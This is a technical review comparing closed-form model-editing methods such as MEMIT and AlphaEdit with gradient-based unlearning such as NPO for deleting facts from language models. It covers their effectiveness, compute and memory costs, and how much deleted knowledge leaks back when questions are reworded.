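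The pattern here looks like the reverse of the one in the LAW study. Editing changed more of the targeted answers than the fine-tuning method, which preserved more knowledge of unrelated subjects. ReLearn did not behave like gradient ascent, which suggests that not all gradient methods are destructive. But some of the scores are too low to interpret. On Llama3-8B-Instruct with ten examples, editing scored 25%, the same as random guessing would, and the fine-tuning method scored 16.7%.

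*GROM* (2026) also uses zsRE, testing a closed-form method on Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For this dataset, the method suppresses unwanted tokens by editing the output head, the final matrix that turns the model's state into a score for each token. Unlike MEMIT, it leaves the MLP layers unchanged.

A much larger experiment in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) covers about 6 million Wikipedia articles, but its models support deletion by design, so it doesn't help a developer whose model already exists. Unlike the LAW study, it compares the results with a retrained model and separates facts that only the deleted article could supply from those that the retrained model still gets right, presumably by inference from other text. On Wiki-Latest, nobody knows how many of the facts that survived MEMIT or LAW a retrained model would also get right.

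LAW takes its keys from the last token of the prompt. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) compared that position with the last token of the subject's name on two Llama models. The subject token improved both forgetting and retention, and raised the overall score from 45.7 to 48.1 on one model and from 51.4 to 53.5 on the other. These averages cover only ten people or things to forget, but they suggest that LAW's second stage may be using the less effective position.

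A replication would be fairly easy to start, because Wang and colleagues released their code and the Wiki-Latest data. Their instructions, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms in *Large Scale Washing* (2024), use one settings file per model for all three lists. The paper gives different values of $\lambda$ for different lists, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check which value the code applies. The index's copy from October 2024 shows no change to the code since June 2024, before the conference version appeared with the lower GPT-J numbers.

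## Do closed-form edits still win against stronger baselines on newer models?

On models released since 2023, closed-form edits have no consistent lead over gradient-based unlearning. AlphaEdit clearly beat gradient difference on Llama-2-7B but did worse than it on Mistral-7B, and it lost to NPO in the one study that tested both. MEMIT left GPT-J usable after an attempt to delete more than 40,000 facts, but an attempt to delete 40 made Llama-2-7B unusable. The results on newer models all come from forget sets of 20 to 400 questions.

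### Pretrained facts on three models

Li and colleagues drew a forget set of 40 questions from 217 about real authors and world facts, which the models had learned in pretraining. Before deletion, ROUGE was 0.82 for Llama-2-7B and 0.86 for Mistral-7B. Every editing method had a refusal as its target. One method, WISE, stores its edits in a side memory and leaves the main weights unchanged, so it isn't closed form and the original facts stay in the model.

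| ROUGE after deletion | Llama-2-7B: forget | Llama-2-7B: retain | Mistral-7B: forget | Mistral-7B: retain | Llama-3.1-8B: forget | Llama-3.1-8B: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not reported | not reported |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Refusal ("DPO") | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
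| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

On Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit forgot more and retained more than gradient difference. On Mistral-7B, it retained more but forgot less. The combined score was 1.40 for AlphaEdit and 1.52 for gradient difference, where a perfect deletion scores 2.

AlphaEdit has the best combined score on Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.33, but about half the words of the old answers still appear in the output. Gradient difference seems to have barely changed this model. Li and colleagues report a single learning rate for it, adapted from the paper that introduced one of their datasets, so a higher rate might have produced a very different result.

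Even on Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit's lead depends on the number of facts.

| Questions to forget | AlphaEdit: forget | AlphaEdit: retain | AlphaEdit: combined | Gradient difference: forget | Gradient difference: retain | Gradient difference: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| 60 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.64 |
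| 80 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1.64 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 1.60 |

The main comparison uses 40 questions, where gradient difference does worst. With 100 questions it scored 1.78, higher than any AlphaEdit score in the table. Such large swings between neighbouring question counts suggest a lot of noise, and the study reports no repeated runs.

Gradient difference may also have had an unfair advantage. For each forget-set question, it trains on one randomly chosen retain question, while the editing methods use none. Li and colleagues drew both the retain set and the test questions from the remainder of the 217 questions, and they don't say whether they kept the two apart. If they didn't, a run with 40 questions to forget would train on up to 23% of the test questions in each epoch, and a run with 100 would train on up to 85%.

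The baseline labelled DPO is probably weaker than its name suggests. The formula in the appendix is for supervised refusal fine-tuning with a retain loss, a method that doesn't directly lower the probability of the old answer. Unless the code differs from the formula, the study includes neither preference-based refusal training nor NPO, and gradient difference is the strongest baseline compared with AlphaEdit.

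A model can have a low forget-set ROUGE and still give poor answers. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, Llama-2-7B edited with AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago". Li and colleagues had 20 people rate the trustworthiness of answers from 1 to 5, and counted only the answers that the raters considered forgotten. AlphaEdit averaged 1.88, compared with 1.55 for gradient difference, 2.56 for the refusal baseline and 3.16 for WISE. Giving AlphaEdit a tailored refusal for each question raised its rating only to 2.01.

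### Fine-tuned facts reverse the order

PISTOL is a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models until they answered every question correctly, then deleted the answers to 20 or 40 of them. In the 40-question runs, they also tested the models on world facts learned in pretraining. The results below are for Llama-2-7B.

| ROUGE after deletion | 20 questions: forget | 20 questions: other contracts | 40 questions: forget | 40 questions: other contracts | 40 questions: world facts |
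|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Refusal ("DPO") | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| WISE | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

AlphaEdit deleted the chosen contract facts, but it also lost most of the others in the 20-question run and nearly all of them in the 40-question run. Gradient difference was the only method that forgot a lot in both runs and kept the remaining contracts.

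Li and colleagues suggest that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editing suits the pretrained kind because researchers designed it for that. This may be true, but their experiment can't show it, because the two datasets differ in content as well as in when the model learned them. The PISTOL questions all concern similar contracts, while the world facts cover unrelated people and places.

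Another possible explanation comes from how AlphaEdit works. It protects the directions that keys from Wikipedia text use heavily, and invented companies don't appear in Wikipedia. Questions about similar contracts probably have similar keys, so an edit to one contract would shift the outputs for the rest. The results on Llama-2-7B fit this explanation well, since the edited model scored 0.73 on world facts and 0.01 on the other contracts. Mistral-7B is a poor fit because AlphaEdit destroyed the world facts as well, scoring 0.02 on both after 40 deletions, while gradient difference kept 0.63 of the contracts and 0.84 of the world facts.

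Gradient difference also trains on other contracts as its retain set, so a fairer test would add the keys of those contracts to the set that AlphaEdit protects. Another test would fine-tune a model on invented facts about unrelated subjects. If AlphaEdit preserved those facts, the problem would be the similarity of the contracts rather than fine-tuning.

Most bulk deletion lists contain pretrained facts, so the world-fact results are more relevant. But a list of hundreds of facts about one company's staff would resemble PISTOL in the way that may matter most.

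### Why did MEMIT fail on 40 facts?

MEMIT reduced Llama-2-7B's retain-set ROUGE to 0.21 with 20 world facts and to 0.01 with 40. When Wang and colleagues used it on 26,896 facts in GPT2-XL, the benchmark average fell by less than a point. The number of facts can't explain the greater damage to Llama-2-7B. If Li and colleagues used a covariance weight of 15,000, the value for GPT-J, the formula would have had 375 ordinary keys for each of the 40 facts, compared with fewer than four per fact in GPT2-XL.

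The Llama-2-7B model may not have collapsed. A model that refused every question in fluent English would also score about zero on both sets, since "I don't know" shares no words with most answers. Li and colleagues classify a model with near-zero scores on both sets as non-functional, but they don't report perplexity on ordinary text, which would distinguish a broken model from one that refuses everything. Their probability measure can't distinguish the two because they define it on the answer the model generates, so MEMIT's high value of 0.82 shows only that the model was confident in what it wrote.

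Whatever the state of the model, the two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

Wang and colleagues used MEMIT to make the model output a single end-of-text token, while Li and colleagues used whole refusal sentences as the target. MEMIT changes the model's state at one position in the prompt, and that change has to do more to produce a whole sentence than to end the text.

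*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) directly tested the effect of the target. It used ROME, MEMIT's single-fact predecessor, to edit Llama-2-7B on all 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set. The target was either the word "dummy", a wrong answer in the style of the original, or an evasive answer written by GPT-4 that named the subject and changed the topic.

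| Target for ROME | Accuracy on edited questions | Accuracy on unrelated questions | Retain-set ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dummy" | 0.985 | 0.313 | 0.089 |
| Wrong answer | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.090 |
| Evasive answer | 0.090 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

With sentence-length targets, the edits failed and the model wrote gibberish. Changing the learning rate and the limit on edit size didn't fix the wrong-answer version. With "dummy" as the target, the edits worked, but the model still lost most of its knowledge of the other invented authors. The experiment used 400 edits, though, far more than the 32 at which Meng and colleagues saw ROME begin to degrade. It is therefore evidence that target length is one cause of failure, but it doesn't show that long targets would ruin a MEMIT batch of 40.

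To save computation, Li and colleagues estimated the key covariance from 1,000 text samples, compared with 100,000 in the LAW study. The smaller sample was probably still large enough. In tests reported in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), MEMIT on Llama-2-7B reliably performed almost as well as normal with ten recorded keys per input dimension, or about 110,000 in total. The full procedure records 44 million keys, so 1% of the samples should still supply around 440,000. With much less data, and batches of 1 to 10 edits, the matrix sometimes had no inverse. ROME also failed in Li and colleagues' experiments, even though they left its covariance setting at the default.

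MEMIT's best settings vary from model to model. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) changed several of them between GPT-J and a LLaMA model.

| Model | Edited layers | Covariance weight λ | Largest allowed change to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 3 to 8 | 15,000 | 0.75 times its length |
| GPT-NeoX | 6 to 10 | 20,000 | 0.3 times its length |
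| LLaMA | 5 to 10 | 4,000 | 0.9 times its length |

Li and colleagues kept the default settings of EasyEdit, a shared code library, except for the number of covariance samples. Wang and colleagues did try to adapt MEMIT to Llama-2-7B and couldn't get it to work well either, so the model and its settings may well be the cause of the poor results.

In the LAW study, Wang and colleagues solved for all the facts together. Li and colleagues blame MEMIT's failure on "editing length" and describe the methods in terms of sequences of edits, but they don't say whether they gave MEMIT the 40 facts as one batch. If they gave it the facts one at a time, nothing in the formula would have stopped later edits from disturbing earlier ones, and the two studies would have tested different procedures.

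The settings and the order of the edits seem more likely causes than the covariance, and long targets may have made either problem worse. Someone could test this with little compute by giving MEMIT the same 40 facts on Llama-2-7B in one batch with an end-of-text target, then changing one condition at a time.

### Merging several questions into one edit

Li and colleagues got MEMIT working again by joining several forget-set questions into one long prompt and pairing it with a single refusal. This is possible because many deleted facts can share the same reply, whereas each inserted fact needs its own. They tested the method on 80 facts with Llama-2-7B.

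| Questions per edit | Number of edits | ROME: forget | ROME: retain | MEMIT: forget | MEMIT: retain | MEMIT: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.24 |

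The main text gives MEMIT a score of 1.632 with five questions per edit, compared with 1.636 for AlphaEdit and 1.596 for gradient difference. The appendix instead lists 1.632 for four questions and 1.646 for five. With either figure, MEMIT roughly ties with AlphaEdit and leads gradient difference by at most 0.05. Li and colleagues also seem to have chosen the number of questions per edit using the same scores.

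Merging edits also made the collapse less severe. Retain-set ROUGE was 0.21 after 20 ordinary edits and 0.71 after 20 merged edits, which covered four times as many facts. Both sets of edits used refusals as targets, and apparently the same reduced covariance, so neither the targets nor the covariance can be enough on its own to ruin the model. Merging changes the prompt and therefore probably the key, but Li and colleagues don't investigate why an edit to a string of questions changes the model's answer to each question asked separately.

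Merging in this form is unlikely to work for long lists. The model already failed with 40 merged edits, and merging more questions into each edit left more of the facts in the model. At five questions per edit, 10,000 facts would still require 2,000 edits.

### NPO beats AlphaEdit on GONE

Dahal and colleagues ran NPO and AlphaEdit on the same facts from Wikidata, a public database. Their forgetting score is one minus ROUGE-L, so higher is better. The retained score is ROUGE-L on other facts about the same subjects.

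| Method | Llama-3-8B: forgetting | Llama-3-8B: retained | Mistral-7B: forgetting | Mistral-7B: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.074 | 0.728 | 0.253 | 0.653 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.746 | 0.985 | 0.834 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.938 | 0.992 | 0.717 |
| Preference baseline ("UL-DPO") | 0.628 | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.725 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.514 | 0.831 | 0.369 |
| WISE | 0.324 | 0.591 | 0.758 | 0.222 |

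NPO forgot more and retained more than AlphaEdit on both models. It did so again when Dahal and colleagues replaced the questions with fill-in-the-blank sentences. (The table leaves out a baseline labelled GD, because their appendix expands the label as gradient descent, not gradient difference.)

This retained score is an especially hard test for AlphaEdit, because all the facts about a subject share essentially the same key. AlphaEdit kept 71% of the original retained score on Llama-3-8B and 57% on Mistral-7B. In Li and colleagues' test with 40 world facts, where the retained questions came from a general collection, it kept 84% on Llama-2-7B and 77% on Mistral-7B. The models and metrics differ, but the mathematics predicts lower retention when the retained facts share a subject with the deleted one. GONE is the better guide for a developer who must delete one fact about a person and keep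 the rest.

Dahal and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each gradient method on each model, choosing whichever of four values best balanced forgetting and retention. For AlphaEdit, they took most settings from earlier work. The LAW study tuned the closed-form methods more than the gradient methods, so differences in tuning could explain part of the change in which method won.

The ranking of methods also depends on the kind of fact. For common-sense relations from ConceptNet, such as what an object is used for, AlphaEdit and WISE appeared to do better than gradient ascent and NPO on Llama-3-8B. Dahal and colleagues take this as a sign that common-sense knowledge lies deeper in the weights.

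Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. Its own method, which adds neighbouring facts to NPO, has a forgetting score of 1.000 on Llama-3-8B in the main results but 0.062 in a robustness test under apparently normal conditions. Gradient ascent is supposed to lower the probability of the answers being forgotten, but the reported probability rises from 0.943 to 0.995. Neither problem involves AlphaEdit's results, but together they make NPO's lead less certain than a gap this large would normally be.

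Hossain and Kagal also report that editing can forget better than gradient-based unlearning, but their results give closed-form deletion little support. ROME with the "dummy" target had a forget quality of 0.121, above the 0.05 threshold for resembling a retrained model, and none of their gradient baselines reached that threshold. However, its model utility was only 0.153, compared with 0.589 for gradient difference and 0.538 for refusal fine-tuning. The edited model also answered forget-set questions by repeating "dummy", which a retrained model would not do. It still passed the threshold because forget quality is calculated from the probabilities of supplied answers, not from the text the model writes.

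The other method that passed, IKE, scored 0.249 with a utility of 0.473. It puts examples of the desired answers in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with access to the model could recover the facts by leaving out the examples. WISE kept its utility in this study partly because the software didn't apply WISE's edits when the model generated text. Hossain and Kagal didn't test MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

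Neither study tests deletion of anywhere near thousands of facts. GONE's forget set has 1,614 prompts, but these include reworded, reversed and multi-step versions of the same facts, and only 180 are direct questions of the kind used for unlearning. Hossain and Kagal used 400 questions. The shortest list in the LAW study has 1,212 known facts, three times the number of questions Hossain and Kagal used.

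## Is the closed-form route cheaper to run?

Closed-form deletion usually takes more computation than gradient-based unlearning, although the matrix formula itself takes almost none. For the 40,182 facts in Wiki-Latest that GPT-J had learned, MEMIT's search for target vectors takes about a hundred times as many operations as one epoch of gradient ascent. MEMIT can still need less computation for small, frequent requests, because the developer can estimate the key covariance once and reuse it.

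### What each method has to compute

A forward pass, which turns text into predictions, takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about two more to carry the error back through the layers and another two to work out how to change each weight. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $T$ tokens for $E$ epochs therefore takes about $6NTE$ operations.

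A retain set adds its own tokens to $T$. Using one retain example for every forget example, as Li and colleagues do, roughly doubles the compute. NPO also needs the probability of each answer under the reference model. If a second copy of the model runs alongside the first, each forget-set token takes $8N$ FLOPs instead of $6N$. But the reference model never changes, so a developer can compute these probabilities once and store one number per fact. SimNPO needs no reference model.

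Refusal training with a stock list of replies takes about as much compute as ordinary training. Tailored refusals take more because the model has to generate them. Li and colleagues' prompt contains instructions and three examples, so the model might process about 250 tokens for each refusal.

MEMIT uses compute in four steps. It first estimates the key covariance from ordinary text, then searches for a target vector for each fact. At each edited layer, it runs further forward passes to collect the keys, then solves a linear system for the weight change. The search needs a backward pass but no gradients for the weights, so it takes about $4N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters.

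### An estimate for 40,182 facts

Suppose each fact is 20 tokens long and the model has 6 billion parameters. The forget set then has 803,640 tokens, and one epoch of gradient ascent takes

$$6 \times (6\times10^9) \times 803{,}640 \approx 2.9\times10^{16}$$

operations. A target search with 25 steps and six prompts per fact takes

$$4 \times (6\times10^9) \times 803{,}640 \times 25 \times 6 \approx 2.9\times10^{18}$$

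The second figure is 100 times the first. This ratio depends only on the number of steps and prompts, so it stays the same for a longer list or a larger model.

| Step | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, one epoch | 0.8 million | $2.9\times10^{16}$ |
| NPO with an equally large retain set, ten epochs | 16 million | $5.9\times10^{17}$ |
| Writing tailored refusals | 10 million | $1.2\times10^{17}$ |
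| MEMIT: target search | 121 million | $2.9\times10^{18}$ |
| MEMIT: keys for six layers | up to 29 million | up to $3.5\times10^{17}$ |
| MEMIT: matrix calculations for six layers | none | $1.9\times10^{14}$ |
| MEMIT: covariance, one full pass over the text | 44 million | $5.3\times10^{17}$ |

Most of the computation in a "closed-form" deletion is the gradient descent used in the target search. The matrix calculations take less than a ten-thousandth as many operations as that search.

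Meng and colleagues published the 25-step setting for GPT-J, but they don't state the number of prompts for MEMIT, so the six used here are an assumption. For ROME, they used 20 random prefixes of five or ten tokens. With the same prefixes, MEMIT's search would take about 4.6 times as many operations as in the table.

The measured times fit the lower figure better. The search took 2.35 seconds per fact on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU (the processor running the model). If each search took the $7.2\times10^{13}$ operations assumed here, the GPU performed about 31 trillion operations per second. Its rated peak is about 39 trillion in single precision, which stores each number in four bytes. It could have done several times as much work only by using a faster number format.

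The estimate may be somewhat high. GPT-J has 28 layers, and the search changes the state only after layer 8, so the earlier layers produce the same result at every step. An implementation that stored this result could skip about a third of the work.

LAW takes more compute than MEMIT because it starts from a complete MEMIT edit. Its optimization works on matrices rather than text, so even 1,000 steps on each of six layers would take fewer operations than one epoch of gradient ascent. Querying the model on the remaining facts before each layer would add at most three epochs' worth of operations. LAW's total should therefore be only slightly higher than MEMIT's, but Wang and colleagues don't report running times, only that they had eight A6000 GPUs and that each experiment fits on one.

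### What a shared target could save

MEMIT searches separately for each fact, which may be unnecessary when every deletion has the same target, such as the end-of-text token.

The safest way to save time is to search for one target per subject instead of one per fact. Facts about one subject share essentially the same key, so if the developer finds separate targets for James Gobbo's residence and his birthplace, the least-squares fit has to compromise between them. One search over both prompts would avoid this, but it saves time only if it needs fewer prompts per fact.

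The developer could go further and search on a sample of 1,000 facts, then use the average of the resulting vectors for the whole list. The sample would take $7.2\times10^{13}$ operations per fact, or $7.2\times10^{16}$ in total. Including the key passes, the edit would then take about as much compute as 15 epochs of gradient ascent, instead of more than 100. It's unclear whether one vector would work for thousands of different subjects. The developer could also start from the average and run a few steps for each fact, which would save less compute but allow for differences between subjects. Early stopping, as Gupta and colleagues use it, would also shorten the search.

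The merged prompts that Li and colleagues tested probably save less computation than you would expect from the number of edits. Putting five questions in each edit cuts the number of searches to a fifth, but each prompt is about five times as long, so the model processes nearly the same number of tokens.

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deletes facts by multiplying the weight matrix by another matrix, which removes the directions of the old outputs and steers the unwanted keys towards a neutral target, the end-of-text token. The main decomposition in this closed-form step took less than 0.6 seconds for 1,000 facts on Llama-3.2-3B. The full procedure took 3.35 to 3.82 hours, most of it spent extracting keys and values and editing the layers one by one.

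Lin and colleagues also derived a formula for larger forget sets, but it was impractical because it requires inverting a $d^2 \times d^2$ matrix, where $d$ is the length of the model's internal vectors. Even with $d = 1{,}000$, the matrix would have a trillion entries and take up 4 terabytes in single precision. They therefore solved the same problem with gradient descent.

### Measured times

Only the ZeroUnlearn row below times deletion. The other rows time the insertion of new facts, which for MEMIT involves the same steps.

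| Method | Model and hardware | Facts | Time | Seconds per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-J, one A6000 | 10,000 | 98 seconds | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | GPT-J, one A6000 | 10,000 | 0.48 hours | 0.17 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J, one A6000 | 10,000 | 7.44 hours | 2.7 |
| ROME | GPT-J, one A6000 | 10,000 | 12.29 hours | 4.4 |
| MEMIT in half precision | LLaMA | 10,000 | 3.6 hours | 1.3 |
| ZeroUnlearn | Llama-3.2-3B | 1,000 | 3.35 to 3.82 hours | 12 to 14 |
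| MEMOIR | LLaMA-3, one A100 | 1,000 | about 3 hours | 11 |
| MEMOIR | Mistral, one A100 | 1,000 | about 4 hours | 14 |

The first four rows, from Meng and colleagues, are the only comparison on the same model and hardware. MEMIT took almost 16 times as long as fine-tuning and was also slower than MEND, but neither of the faster methods achieved the same result. The fine-tuning baseline changed only layer 21, which shortened its backward pass, and the resulting model could no longer write properly. MEND uses a separate network, trained in advance, to predict weight changes. Its time of 98 seconds excludes that training, and MEND had almost no effect on GPT-J at 10,000 edits.

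The target search took 6.54 of MEMIT's 7.44 hours, and the insertion took the other 0.90. Meng and colleagues ran the searches one at a time, but note that a developer could batch them because the searches are independent. Splitting the list among several GPUs would also shorten the wait, but it wouldn't reduce the number of operations.

*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits took 9 hours on GPT-J, and attributes the shorter time on LLaMA to half precision, which stores each number in two bytes. Numerical precision can therefore affect running time as much as the choice between MEMIT and ROME.

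*MEMOIR* (2025) shows that newer editors aren't necessarily faster. It trains each edit with gradient descent as soon as the request arrives, so it can't share work across a batch. Making 600 edits from a dataset of hallucinations took about 4 hours on LLaMA-3 and 6 hours on Mistral, or about 24 and 36 seconds per edit.

At the speed Meng and colleagues measured, a MEMIT edit for 40,182 facts would take about 30 hours on one A6000, not counting the covariance estimate. If gradient ascent ran at the same 31 trillion operations per second, one epoch would take about 16 minutes and five epochs about 80 minutes. Nobody seems to have timed MEMIT against gradient ascent or NPO on the same forget set and hardware, so the gap in hours is an estimate.

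### One batch or many solves

Solving the matrix repeatedly takes a lot of compute. Lyu and colleagues timed the matrix work for 500 edits, excluding the target search, on an H100, a newer NVIDIA GPU with 80 GB of memory.

| Edits per batch | Llama-3-8B: AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B: EvoEdit | Qwen2.5-7B: AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B: EvoEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,314 seconds | 662 seconds | 3,251 seconds | 1,494 seconds |
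| 10 | 225 seconds | 142 seconds | 462 seconds | 169 seconds |
| 100 | 22 seconds | 9 seconds | 40 seconds | 11 seconds |

On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit took 2.6 seconds for a batch of one and 4.4 seconds for a batch of 100, so run time depended far more on the number of batches than on the number of facts. The matrix work alone would take about 29 hours for 40,182 requests processed one at a time.

AlphaEdit solves a system whose size depends on the length of a key, which is 14,336 in this model. EvoEdit rearranges the formula so that the size depends on the number of facts in the batch instead. This cut the solving time for 500 single edits from 1,314 seconds to 1.4 seconds, although updating the projection took another 661 seconds. The rearrangement wouldn't help with a single batch of 40,182 facts, because the number of facts is larger than the key length.

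### The covariance estimate

The times for MEMIT above leave out its longest one-time step, estimating the covariance. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* reports that this step, with the usual 44 million tokens, takes 36 hours for GPT-J and about 40 for Llama-2-7B on one A6000. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) likewise gives a range of hours to days. Editing 40,182 facts in GPT-J would therefore take about 66 hours in total, more than half of it for the covariance.

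Part of this time looks avoidable. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* reports 6 hours per edited layer for GPT-J, which suggests that the standard code reads the text again for each of the six layers. A single pass could record the keys for all six and stop after layer 8.

The paper proposes reading less text. MEMIT's formula inverts a matrix built from keys, which is possible only if the number of independent keys is at least the length of a key (6,400 for GPT2-XL and 16,384 for GPT-J). Some edits failed at this minimum, but twice the minimum was enough for both models, and the paper recommends ten times the minimum as a general setting. For GPT-J, that is about 164,000 tokens, or 0.4% of the original amount, which would reduce the 36 hours to about 8 minutes if the time falls in proportion.

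The tests behind this recommendation covered batches of up to 1,024 inserted facts and did not include sequential editing or benchmarks of general ability. The covariance protects everything outside the forget set, so a developer with tens of thousands of deletions should check retained utility before relying on the smaller sample.

Li and colleagues used a smaller sample to save computation, which should have cut the 40 hours for Llama-2-7B to less than half an hour.

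### Memory

Training can require much more memory than editing. GPT-J's weights take 24 GB in single precision. Training with Adam, a common algorithm, needs another 24 GB for the gradients and 48 GB for their running averages, for a total of 96 GB before the model processes any text. NPO's reference model would add 24 GB unless the developer stores its probabilities in advance.

MEMIT needs memory for the model's weights, a covariance matrix of about 1 GB for each edited layer, and some working space. Meng and colleagues fitted GPT-J on one 48 GB GPU, but GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, needed at least two GPUs, one for the model in half precision and a slightly smaller one for the edit. Across 1,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, Lyu and colleagues measured peak memory of 36.9 GB for MEMIT, 34.8 GB for AlphaEdit and 31.7 GB for EvoEdit. Lin and colleagues needed 14.9 to 17.4 GB to run ZeroUnlearn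 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

LoRA reduces the memory needed for training because the optimizer needs gradients and averages only for the small added matrices. It also skips most of the weight gradients, which lowers compute from about $6N$ to $4N$ floating-point operations per token. Li and colleagues ran both editing and unlearning methods on a single 48 GB GPU. Limited memory therefore restricts a developer's choice of training method more than it prevents training.

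### Tuning

A developer rarely finds good settings on the first try, and MEMIT has an advantage here because its target vectors don't depend on the covariance weight $\lambda$. The developer can save the vectors and repeat only the insertion. For 10,000 facts on GPT-J, each new value of $\lambda$ would take 0.90 hours instead of 7.44. Changing the last edited layer or the limit on $\delta_i$ requires a new search for the target vectors, and adding a layer requires a new covariance matrix too.

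A gradient method has to start again from the original model for each new learning rate. *OpenUnlearning* allowed each method 27 trials, and repeating the ten-epoch NPO run above that many times would take $1.6\times10^{19}$ operations. MEMIT would take $1.2\times10^{19}$ if one target search served all 27 insertions. On these assumptions, MEMIT needs five times as many operations as NPO for a single run but about a quarter fewer for 27 trials.

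Tuning on a smaller sample of facts would reduce both costs, but the best settings for the sample may not be the best for the full set. Meng and colleagues found that the best weight decay (a penalty that limits how far the weights move) for their fine-tuning baseline depended strongly on the number of edits. To save computation, they tuned it only for 10,000 edits.

### When reusing the covariance pays off

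For a single large deletion, reusing the covariance doesn't matter, and training takes less compute than MEMIT unless tuning accounts for most of the compute. Even when the covariance can be reused, training takes less compute if the retain set shrinks with the forget set. At the speed assumed above, ten epochs of NPO with one retain example per fact would take about 0.5 seconds per fact, compared with 2.7 seconds for MEMIT with the covariance already computed.

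If every training run needs a retain set of a fixed size, MEMIT can be faster than NPO for small requests. Suppose requests arrive in groups of 100 facts, and each NPO run trains for ten epochs on the same 10,000 retain sentences of 20 tokens. Training would take about 39 minutes per request, nearly all of it on the retain set. MEMIT would take about 5 minutes, because the covariance already summarizes the text it has to protect. Saving roughly 35 minutes per request would make up for a 36-hour covariance estimate after about 60 requests, or an 8-minute estimate after the first request. With more than about 1,000 facts per request, NPO would be faster again.

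These savings last only while the covariance still describes the model. Each edit slightly changes the inputs to later layers, and further training can change all the keys. A developer who fine-tunes the model between requests should therefore estimate the covariance again, which would cancel the savings if it took 36 hours but hardly affect them if it took 8 minutes.

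## How much comes back when the question is reworded?

Rewording a question recovers some deleted facts after most methods, and reversing it usually recovers far more. After MEMIT deleted the CounterFact facts from GPT-J, the model still answered reworded questions at about half its original rate. AlphaEdit leaked less than gradient difference in one small test and more than NPO in another. Nobody seems to have tested a gradient method with reworded questions on thousands of facts.

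### Why rewording affects the methods differently

MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute a fact's key at the end of the subject's name, so "James Gobbo resides in" and "James Gobbo makes his home in" produce the same key, and the edited layers change the model's state in the same way. Later layers could still respond differently to the two wordings, because MEMIT found its target vector using only the original one.

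A question such as "In which suburb does James Gobbo live?" puts new words before the name, which can change the key. *SUIT* (2025), an editing method that uses the same kind of key, follows ROME in averaging the key over several prefixes to help it generalize. If an edit covers one fact with key $k$, and the reworded question has key $k'$, the fraction of the edit that still applies is

$$\frac{k^T C^{-1} k'}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

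where $C = KK^T$ is the key covariance. Take the two-input layer from the earlier example, in which ordinary text uses the first direction four times as heavily as the second. If rewording moves the key from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(1, 0)$, the two vectors still have a cosine similarity of 0.89, but only half of the edit applies. The formula concentrates the weight change in rarely used directions, so a small difference there matters a lot. AlphaEdit relies on those directions even more heavily, which could make it more sensitive to rewording.

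Renaming the subject is a harder test. In *SUIT*'s example, the key for "Chrome" comes from its last token, "rome", which a question about "Google's browser" doesn't contain. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) examined how the keys for 100 CounterFact facts shift in LLaMA-2, using reworded prompts, ten alternative names for each subject and 512 tokens of unrelated text. It concluded that keys taken from the model's internal vectors cannot meet its requirements for robustness and specificity. An edit that responds to a wider range of keys will apply to more rewordings but also change more facts about other subjects.

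LAW's second stage uses a key from the end of the prompt, so rewording the relation can weaken that stage even when the underlying MEMIT edit still works.

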